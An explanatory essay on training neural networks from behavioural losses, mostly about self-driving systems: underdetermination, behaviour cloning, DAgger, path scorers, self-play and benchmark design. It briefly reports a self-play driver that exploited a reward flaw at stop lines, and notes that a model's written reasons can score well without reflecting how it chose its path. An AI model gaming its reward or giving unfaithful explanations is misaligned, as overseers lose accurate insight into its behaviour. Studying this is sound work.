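# Training networks on behaviour, and understanding how the trained network does the task

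## What a loss over behaviour specifies and what it leaves open

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To set the weights, engineers usually collect examples of a task or build a simulation of it, define a score for the network's outputs, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the score is good. Language models, image classifiers and many self-driving systems are trained with some version of this procedure.

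The score usually depends only on the outputs. A good score is evidence that the network does the task, but it leaves open how the network does it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms that result. People disagree about how much this matters. Much of the disagreement comes from a fact about the arithmetic of training that can be shown with a two-weight model.

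### Networks, weights and the loss

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight on its connection, then adds up the products and a bias, which is another adjustable number. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) calls this sum the unit's score. A fixed nonlinear function is then applied to the score. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. The architecture is the number of layers and units, the connections between them, and the nonlinear function the units use. Engineers normally fix the architecture before training starts, so what the network learns is stored in its weights and biases (from here on, "weights" covers both).

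For example, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a network that takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs one number, a steering command. The number is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so it is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 weights. By March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of recorded human driving, with each video frame matched to the driver's steering command at that moment. They also added shifted and rotated copies of the images, with the steering command altered to bring the car back into position within two seconds, because a network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from its own mistakes.

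This method goes by the name of behaviour cloning: training a network to give the action that a human expert took in the same recorded situation. It needs a measure of how far the network is from the expert. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual one for continuous actions such as steering, the mean squared error:

L(w) = (1/M) · Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − f(sᵢ, w)‖²

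L is the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible. M is the number of recorded moments, sᵢ is what the camera recorded at moment i, aᵢ is what the driver did, and f(sᵢ, w) is the output of the network with weights w. For a single steering number, the double bars mean the size of the difference. This is squared, so an error of 0.2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1. A loss that depends only on a system's outputs or their consequences is a behavioural loss. A reward that training makes as large as possible also counts as one, with its sign reversed.

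The early layers of the network compute the activations h of some middle layer from the image, and the later layers compute the steering command from h, so f(s, w) can be written as g(h(s, w), w). The loss contains h only inside this expression, with no separate term or target value for it. If two networks give the same steering command on all M images, they have exactly the same loss, even if the activations of one represent the edges of the road and those of the other follow a pattern that nobody could name.

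Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activations of their network's first two layers for a picture of an unpaved road. The outline of the road stood out clearly, though nobody had trained the network to detect it. A picture of a forest with no road gave mostly noise. This is good evidence that the layers carried information about the road, but weaker evidence about how the network steered, because the display does not show which activations the later layers used. The team also remarked that, in a network trained this way, the parts that extract features cannot be cleanly separated from the parts that control the car. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

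The recipe is still in use. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network in a driving simulator with the same type of loss, which penalises differences from an autopilot's throttle, brake and steering. Kieto calls a low loss on held-back recordings "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability".

### How gradient descent changes the weights

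Training starts from weights that are more or less random, and improves them in small steps. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) pictures the loss of a two-weight network as a landscape, with the weights as the map coordinates and the loss as the height of the ground. The gradient is the list of slopes at the present position, one for each weight. It gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

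new w = old w − α · (gradient of L at old w)

The number α is the learning rate. Santana explains that a very small α makes progress slow, while a large one can overshoot the minimum. A network with 250,000 weights has 250,000 slopes to work out at each step, and doing this one at a time would be far too slow. An algorithm called backpropagation finds them all with an amount of computation proportional to that needed to compute the output once. In practice, engineers estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples rather than the full data set.

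For the squared error with a single output, the slope for any one weight wₖ works out as

∂L/∂wₖ = −(2/M) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − f(sᵢ, w)) · ∂f(sᵢ, w)/∂wₖ

The last factor, the sensitivity of the output to that weight, depends on the network's internal activations, so they affect how the weights change during training. But this sensitivity is multiplied by the error, so once the error is zero at every recorded moment, every slope is zero and the weights stop changing, whatever the network is doing inside.

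### The brake and the dashboard light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, to show how badly behaviour cloning can go wrong. A network whose input includes the dashboard can get a low training loss by braking when the light is on. But the light is an effect of braking, so a network that does this drives badly on the road, where no human presses the pedal. A network with the dashboard masked out has to use the view of the road instead.

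A stripped-down version fits into two weights. Let x₁ be 1 when the car ahead brakes and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ be 1 when the dashboard light is on. The right output is 1 (brake) when x₁ is 1, and 0 when x₁ is 0. In all the recordings the light agrees with the car ahead, so x₂ always equals x₁. The model's output is

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

When nobody brakes, both inputs are 0 and the output is 0, which is correct for any weights at all. When the car ahead brakes, both inputs are 1 and the output is w₁ + w₂, which ought to be 1. That is the only demand the data make. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 has a loss of exactly zero, and there are infinitely many such pairs. They part company as soon as the light and the car ahead disagree:

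| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Loss on the recordings | Output when the car ahead brakes and the light is off | Output when the light is on and the car ahead is not braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The model with weights (1, 0) is preferable because the model with weights (0, 1) runs into the car ahead if the bulb fails.

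Gradient descent that starts at (0.3, −0.1) settles at the pair (0.7, 0.3). Only the moments of braking add to the loss. Over those moments, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is 0.64 at the start, and the slope for both weights is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) = −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.16 to each weight, giving (0.46, 0.06), and the loss falls to about 0.23. The second step adds 0.096 to each, giving (0.556, 0.156). The steps keep shrinking as the weights approach (0.7, 0.3).

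The two inputs are always equal, so the two slopes are too, and each step moves both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its starting value of 0.4, and the data determine only their sum. If the weights start at (−0.1, 0.3) instead, the same procedure ends at (0.3, 0.7), a model that relies mostly on the light.

This is a case of a general result. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that if many settings of a linear model's weights give zero loss and gradient descent reaches one of them, it reaches the one nearest its starting point, whatever the step size. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that one can make gradient descent reach any given zero-loss solution by choosing where it starts. The solution also depends on the algorithm. The 2018 paper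 gives an example with a single data point where natural gradient descent, a variant that rescales each step, ends at different weights for different step sizes. These results are about linear models and do not carry over directly to deep networks, but it would be odd if adding layers made the problem go away.

A million more recordings in which the light agrees with the car ahead would not change the table, and neither would a test on held-back recordings, where the light also agrees. A single recording in which the driver brakes while the light is off would determine both weights, because w₁ must then be 1 and so w₂ must be 0. With two inputs, it is obvious that the light is the one to vary. It is harder to know what to vary in a camera image, which has many thousands of inputs, many of them correlated.

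### Three kinds of underdetermination

Underdetermination means that many different internal solutions achieve the same behavioural loss. The term covers three different cases, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Networks with different weights can perform the same computation. Take a ReLU unit that multiplies its input x by 2 and has an outgoing weight of 3. A unit with the weights 6 and 1 gives the same result for every x, which is 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, also changes the list of weights without changing the output, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues such symmetries for most of the standard building blocks, including the attention mechanism of language models. They don't hinder an engineer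 who wants to know how a car brakes, since a unit's position in its layer hardly matters.

A loss over behaviour leaves a network's internal activations partly open, which can be a problem for anyone who compares patterns of activation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with more units than they need. The spare units can duplicate others, cancel one another out, or feed into nothing. Two such networks can compute exactly the same function even when the similarities between one network's internal responses to different inputs are almost uncorrelated with those in the other.

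**Different computations can produce the same function.** One can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050, and they agree for any other stopping point, though their steps differ. In clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, a person would add and then subtract 12. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do this kind of arithmetic using a Fourier transform, a method built on waves. Researchers worked out how the network did it only after it had learned the task.

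*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from gradient descent, and unit by unit they look radically different. No test of the picture can tell them apart, but changing the weights of the evolved network varies the picture in far more meaningful ways. So how a network computes its output can matter to someone who wants to modify it, even when it makes no difference to someone who only wants to use it.

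**Different functions can agree on the training data.** The dashboard light is one example, and the XOR task is another. Given two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, the output should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The rules |a − b| and max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1) both get all four cases right, but at a = b = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Theiss and colleagues ran gradient descent on XOR from random starting points and got six distinct two-unit networks, which fall into two families that compute different functions.

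Machine-learning researchers often call this last problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain, and warns that these predictors can behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions elsewhere. Both definitions concern only behaviour, so the two skull networks would count as one predictor. Only experiments can show how common the problem is in full-sized networks.

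Whether two rules are different functions or two computations of the same function depends on which inputs can occur. If a and b are only ever 0 or 1, the two XOR rules compute the same function, and the choice between them has no effect on behaviour. If 0.5 can also occur, they are different functions and one of them may be wrong. Similarly, in the car example, relying on the light would do no harm if the light and the car ahead never gave conflicting cues. So a developer who says that the tests cover every situation that matters is implicitly saying that whatever the tests left open makes no difference on the road.

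### What it would mean to understand a network

Anybody can see how the toy car brakes from the weights 0.7 and 0.3, but nobody can see how NVIDIA's network works from its 250,000 weights, although that list is just as complete. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes this point about networks that recognise images or play Go. Researchers can inspect every weight and operation in these networks, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how the processing works. Understanding must therefore be more than having the full description, and people mean several things by the word.

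One meaning of understanding a network is being able to predict what it will do in new situations. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling or improving it. The inclusion of arbitrary inputs is important. A passenger who has ridden in the toy car for a year can predict its braking very well without ever having noticed the light, but someone who knows the weights can also predict that the output will drop to 0.7 on the day the bulb fails.

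Another meaning of understanding is knowledge of causes. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good scientific explanation answers a "why" question and compresses many observations into a few regularities, and an explanation of a network's mechanism should also name causes and be open to refutation. "It braked because the car ahead braked" is true of the model with weights (1, 0) and false of the model with weights (0, 1), though it fits every recorded moment equally well for both. Setting the light by hand will distinguish the two models, but watching longer will not. De Haan and colleagues suggest doing this with the human driver, whose braking would not change, and doing the same with the model reveals w₂ directly.

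In another, practical sense, a mechanic understands an engine if they can repair it or build another. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0 repairs the toy car. For large networks, Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could write a good image recogniser directly, without training, but they say nobody can yet offer one. An engineer with NVIDIA's code and data could rebuild the network by training it again, but still have no idea which cues in the image the new network steers by. So a person can understand a network in one of these senses and not in another, and some of the disagreement about whether anyone understands neural networks is about what "understand" means.

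The literature contains four views on what to do about the internals that a loss over behaviour leaves open. Some engineers hold that behaviour is the right thing to test and improve. Bojarski and colleagues argued along these lines that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. Lillicrap and Kording hold that people can understand the training recipe (the architecture, the loss and the learning rule), but that the trained weights may have no description short enough to grasp. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that Sharkey and colleagues review, aim to find the solution by taking the trained network apart, proposing a role for each part and testing the proposal. Others would rather constrain the internals from the start, for instance by making every decision pass through a layer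 of concepts that people have named, so that there is less to discover afterwards.

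## How driving systems are trained on behaviour

A loss over behaviour can compare a driving network's output with what a person did, or it can measure where the output would take the car. Either way, training corrects only the mistakes that the loss penalises. Much of the work on learned driving is aimed at making the loss penalise more kinds of mistake.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

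Behaviour cloning does not have to use squared errors. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, score a network that outputs steering and acceleration, each on a scale from −1 to 1, with this action loss:

action loss = 0.5 · |steering error| + 0.5 · |acceleration error|

Training averages the steering error over the recorded moments, treating each moment as independent. On the road, the moments are connected because a small steering error changes the next camera image. If the car drifts a little towards the kerb, the new image is slightly unlike anything in the recordings, and the next error is likely to be larger.

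Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

J is the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is how often the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the network's extra cost over the expert's would be at most εT = 0.1 if errors did not compound. Because errors can compound, the bound on the extra cost is 100.

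A case that bad is easy to construct. The network makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive on the recordings, and all of them could fall on the first step, so that one drive in ten starts with a mistake. If the car then never gets back to a familiar situation and does the wrong thing at all 1,000 steps, the average over all drives is 100 mistakes. Real roads are usually more forgiving, since a car ten centimetres off-centre is still in its lane, but a low error on recordings doesn't rule out the bad case.

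Later theory narrows the gap. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is −log p when the network gave probability p to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. After training on n recorded drives of T steps each, the network's total shortfall relative to the expert can grow like T²/n in the standard analysis, but it grows like T/n with the logarithmic loss. Drives that are twice as long therefore need twice as many recordings instead of four times as many. The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert, and that the network uses the same weights at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed again grows like T² in general. In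 experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer runs after Foster and colleagues adjusted the reward for length.

Steering is a harder case because a steering angle can take any value in a range. A network will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, and the better guarantees depend on a kind of match that is only feasible when actions come from a list of separate options. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This holds for any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations, even in systems that damp small disturbances by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems, and the demonstrations don't show which one the imitator is in. The expert's way of stabilising one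 would destabilise the other, so an imitator that copies the expert closely will go wrong in one of them.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that their result does not apply to an imitator that commits to several actions at a time ("chunking"), or that chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on the situation. Cloning also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual course. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated images were a rough, early way to get that spread. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both chunking and wider demonstrations. Many driving networks now output a path several seconds long, which resembles a chunk, but a car that replans ten times a second carries out only the start of each path.

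### Training on corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in the situations that the network gets itself into:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first network on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and engineers record every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
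4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new network on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the network that does best in validation.

In some versions, the expert also does part of the driving in the early rounds, when the network would otherwise spend its time in situations that a better network would never reach.

The loss has the same form as before, but it is now measured in the situations the network itself gets into, including those caused by its mistakes. The extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, the earlier numbers give 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, compared with 100 before. However, it may be harder to make ε as small in the network's own situations. If the expert can't recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as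 T, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A simple linear model steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. When they trained it only on a human expert's laps, adding more laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a player trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck.

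The drawback of asking an expert for corrections is that the expert has to be available throughout training. For Mario, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It could supply any number of corrections, which a human driver can't. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, corrections cannot beat cloning with the logarithmic loss in the worst case. They still expect corrections to help in practice, and think current theory's assumptions are too coarse to show why.

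### Scoring many possible paths

Cloning and DAgger both give the network one correct action for each moment, although a driver often has several good options. If half the drivers in the recordings pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, the steering angle with the lowest squared error takes the car straight into the island.

A path scorer picks from a fixed list of candidate paths. The network takes in the camera image and the list and scores every path, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Early versions were trained to score paths by how closely they matched the human driver's. Later versions add rule-based scores as training targets, which a program can calculate for any path once it knows where the road and the other vehicles are. The network that won a 2024 competition predicted rule-based scores and combined them with a score for similarity to human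 driving.

The organisers of that competition built the benchmark that much of this work uses, *NAVSIM* (2024). The system under test proposes one path from real sensor data, and a simple simulation moves the car along it for four seconds while everyone else does what they did in the recording. The score is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits a road user, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress along the route, as a share of the progress a rule-based planner could safely make. TTC is 0 if, at any point, the car would soon collide if it held its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

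A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. Standing still in a safe place while the road is clear scores 7/12, or 0.58, and hitting a cyclist scores 0. The benchmark reports scores out of 100. Human drivers get 94.8, and they lose nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress. The formula leaves out stop signs and traffic lights, so a path through a red light can get full marks. The second version of the score, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out, multiplies by terms for traffic lights and driving direction, and adds terms for lane keeping and for smoothness from one plan to the next.

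If a program can score any path, the human driver's path may not be necessary as a target. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained a scorer on rule-based scores alone. Their list has 16,384 paths of four seconds each. At each recorded moment s, the weights move in the direction

Σₐ Ψ(s, a) · ∇π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability the network gives path a, and ∇ marks its gradient. Ψ is the path's score under the second NAVSIM formula, minus a penalty for a jerky change from the previous plan, rescaled to average zero. Training therefore makes above-average paths more probable and below-average paths less probable. The list of paths never changes, so the team could compute the scores once and reuse them.

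They also trained versions with parts of the reward missing, which shows very directly how the objective shapes the driving:

| What the reward includes | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Smoothness between plans | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

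The network trained only on safety avoids slightly more collisions than the others, but it drives too slowly and keeps changing its plan, because its loss penalised neither behaviour.

The same network trained to imitate human paths scored 86.2 on these ordinary scenes, slightly better than the 85.3 without imitation. On a harder set of rare and dangerous scenes, the reward-trained scorer got 45.5, against 41.7 for a comparable scorer trained on human driving. Li and colleagues also tried imitating only the highest-scoring path at each moment, and the score fell to 76.7. Many paths score almost equally well, and treating one as the right answer hides what they have in common. The phrase "zero human demonstration" is slightly overstated, because the team built the list of candidate paths by clustering recorded drives.

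### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning extends the score from one path to a whole drive. A simulated car tries actions, receives a reward rₜ at each step, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount γ is slightly below 1. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Most of the systems below use an algorithm called PPO, in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. PPO makes an action more probable if it turns out better than this estimate and less probable if it turns out worse, and it limits how much one update can change these probabilities. The car doesn't need an expert to show it how to recover from mistakes, because it makes its own during training and its later rewards depend on recovering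 from them.

In self-play, copies of the network being trained also drive the other vehicles. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, Apple's simulator for this. It runs 38,400 small worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. One network with six million weights controls them all. It is rewarded for reaching goals and for staying centred and aligned in the lane, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Each simulated driver gets a random mix of these rewards and penalties, so some are cautious and a few drive against the traffic, and the network has to learn to handle all of them. Most simulated driving is uneventful, so the team discards up to 80% of the steps, those where the outcome was close to the second network's prediction.

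A full run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. The network never trained on human driving, yet it beat the best earlier systems on three closed-loop benchmarks, including systems built for each one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed its 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios of one benchmark, nuPlan, and considered none avoidable. In most, the scenario started in an impossible state or sensor noise placed another vehicle inside the car. The network receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users and points along the lanes, which another system must first extract from camera images or other sensor data. *TerraTransfer* uses a self-play policy of this kind as a teacher for an end-to-end network.

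Later self-play drivers have had mixed results. *TerraZero* (2026) reports one that scores higher on nuPlan than both GIGAFLOW (93.8) and the planners that people designed for that benchmark. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a system that was built on GIGAFLOW's ideas, meant for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, and performed worse than GIGAFLOW. It got through intersections without collisions in scenarios the team constructed, but it exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other vehicles giving way. Self-play naturally encourages this reliance because the other vehicles are copies of the same network and usually give way.

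*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely on reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers, so it adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared two versions of training. In one, the learning network also drove up to ten other vehicles, and in the other it drove a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. Average performance was about the same, although the self-play version had trained for twice as many updates. This suggests that practice in a simulator matters more than self-play, at least at that scale.

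### Models that also write out their reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a model that writes a short explanation before it outputs a path. It starts from a model already trained on images and text, takes in several cameras and the car's recent motion, and treats the words and the path as one sequence, in which each part depends on everything before it:

p(reason, path | input) = p(reason | input) · p(path | input, reason)

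With a logarithmic loss, this splits into one term for the words and one for the path. The path covers about six seconds and consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values.

The words also need a training target, but the recordings don't include people's reasons for driving as they did. NVIDIA reconstructs these reasons with a labelling procedure that is part human and part automatic. The labellers choose clips that contain a clear decision and mark the moment when it happens. They note what was visible before that moment and relevant to the decision, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. Then they pick the decision from a fixed list, with entries such as yielding or changing lanes, and write a sentence that combines it with what they noted. In earlier data sets, labellers often saw the whole clip, and some of their explanations cited events that happened after the decision.

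Reinforcement learning follows this supervised stage. A large reasoning model grades the explanations, and a further reward encourages agreement between the explanation and the path. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved the quality of the reasoning by 45%, as scored by a critic model, and its consistency with the action by 37%. Planning was also up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than in a version that outputs only a path, and the car left the road 35% less often in closed-loop simulation.

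The text may well help the model to drive, but it is still a scored output. The loss rewards an explanation for resembling the labels, scoring well with the grader and fitting the path, and an explanation can do all three without describing what actually produced the path. The model produces the path after the text, so the text can influence the path, but nothing in the formula forces it to.

### Open-loop and closed-loop results

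An open-loop test compares a system's proposed path with a recording, and the proposal doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in simulation or on a road. Its actions affect what its sensors pick up next, so its errors can compound, which can't happen in an open-loop test.

The older open-loop tests, which measured distance from the human driver's path, could be very misleading. In nuScenes, a popular data set, about 75% of the scenes are simple straight driving. According to *NAVSIM*, "blind" planners, which use the car's own past motion and no camera images, matched the best systems on nuScenes. *NAVSIM* therefore removed the easy scenes. Holding a constant speed and heading scored 79 before the filtering and about 22 afterwards. A blind planner still scored 65.6, but the camera-based systems scored above 83.

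NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. As *S2Planner* (2026) notes, it scores one path against a fixed future, and the planner never plans again. *NAVSIM* examined how much this matters by running 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners both ways. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score agreed with closed-loop results better than distance from the human path did. Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 improved the agreement. The simpler explanation is that the two tests then cover the same length of time, but errors building up over time would also explain the improvement. According to the paper, a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving.

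LTF, a camera-based imitator, scored 83.8 on NAVSIM but much lower on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with images synthesised from real scenes. Li and colleagues report that it scored 52.8 out of 100 in HUGSIM's easy scenarios and 8.1 in the extreme ones, which feature aggressive drivers. Closing the loop does not explain the whole drop, because the scenes, images and scoring also differ. Li and colleagues' own reward-trained scorer did better, with 66.9 and 9.8, though it had never trained in a closed loop.

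In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), Huang, Qu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the human driving that networks are trained to copy. People drift within their lane for reasons the cameras don't record, and a network that learns to copy the drift may link it to the wrong things in the image. The team replaced points on the human path with the nearest points on the lane's centreline, wherever these were close enough, and penalised paths that would overlap with other vehicles. They tested the network on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in a simulator, where success means arriving in time without a traffic violation (*DriveDPO*, 2025). It did clearly better than a network with the same architecture trained only by imitation, but its mean success rate was only 48.64%.

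Closed-loop test scores also depend on what the test's designers chose to count. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the CARLA benchmark penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not penalise it and strongly rewards progress. Training a system to maximise the nuPlan score would therefore tend to reward running red lights.

### What more data adds

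In the kart experiment, more laps from the expert did not help, and recent results also suggest that variety matters more than volume. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of maps available for self-play. With 10 maps, the car caused a collision in 42.8% of tests among rule-based traffic. This fell to 28.9% with 100 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 it was 3.8%, so the collision rate had stopped improving, though the overall driving score was still rising slowly.

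Human recordings helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. This may not be a general pattern, but it suggests that more human data isn't always better.

For networks that drive from cameras, *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 94.0 after adding 65,000 simulated examples to the training data, and 94.6 after adding 134,000. That 0.6-point gain is about as large as the spread the *NAVSIM* team found when they trained one network three times from different random starting points. The human score is 94.8, so this benchmark has little room left to measure gains from more data. *Alpamayo-R1* reports steady improvement from increasing model size, which NVIDIA raised from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights.

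### What Tesla and Waymo describe

Tesla puts the most weight on human driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports on a post about the company's approach by Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president for self-driving software. A single network takes in sensor data and outputs driving controls, and training adjusts all of it together. Elluswamy argues that human examples teach the network judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to steer around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. The fleet provides the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, from which Tesla selects the most useful examples. Engineers test new versions in a learned simulator that responds to what the car does.

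Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a larger role to scores other than similarity to human driving. Waymo says replaying recordings is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car, so it uses large closed-loop simulations, which also make reinforcement learning possible. A separate AI critic looks for undesirable driving in simulation and on the road, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so that the driving system does not evaluate itself.

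Waymo also argues that using a single network to turn pixels into steering risks failures that nobody can explain. To address this, it uses an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. This layer also checks behaviour, since it examines the path and not the computation that produced it.

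## The view that behaviour is the right thing to test

Some engineers would judge a whole driving system by its behaviour alone, as Waymo's checking layer is used to check a path. They would train the system on good driving, then pass or fail it on how it drives. This view combines a claim about building, that people should train competence from behaviour, with a claim about testing, that behaviour is the right evidence of competence. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

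### The bitter lesson

The case for learning rests largely on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more and more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, computation gets much cheaper, and somebody else does better with search or learning on a larger scale.

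Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded at Go 20 years later, with self-play added. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs searched for edges and simple solid shapes, but the field now relies on networks with only a few built-in assumptions.

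Sutton ends the essay by arguing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space or objects and build only the methods that can discover such things. His argument is about what people put into a network before training, so it doesn't count against studying the network afterwards. Someone can train a network with no built-in notion of a lane and still examine what it learned.

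Sutton's examples are also slightly favourable to learning. In chess and Go the score is the whole goal, so a program that wins with moves nobody understands has still succeeded. A driving score is only someone's attempt to specify the goal, and more computation makes a car better at whatever the score rewards, even if that isn't what people wanted.

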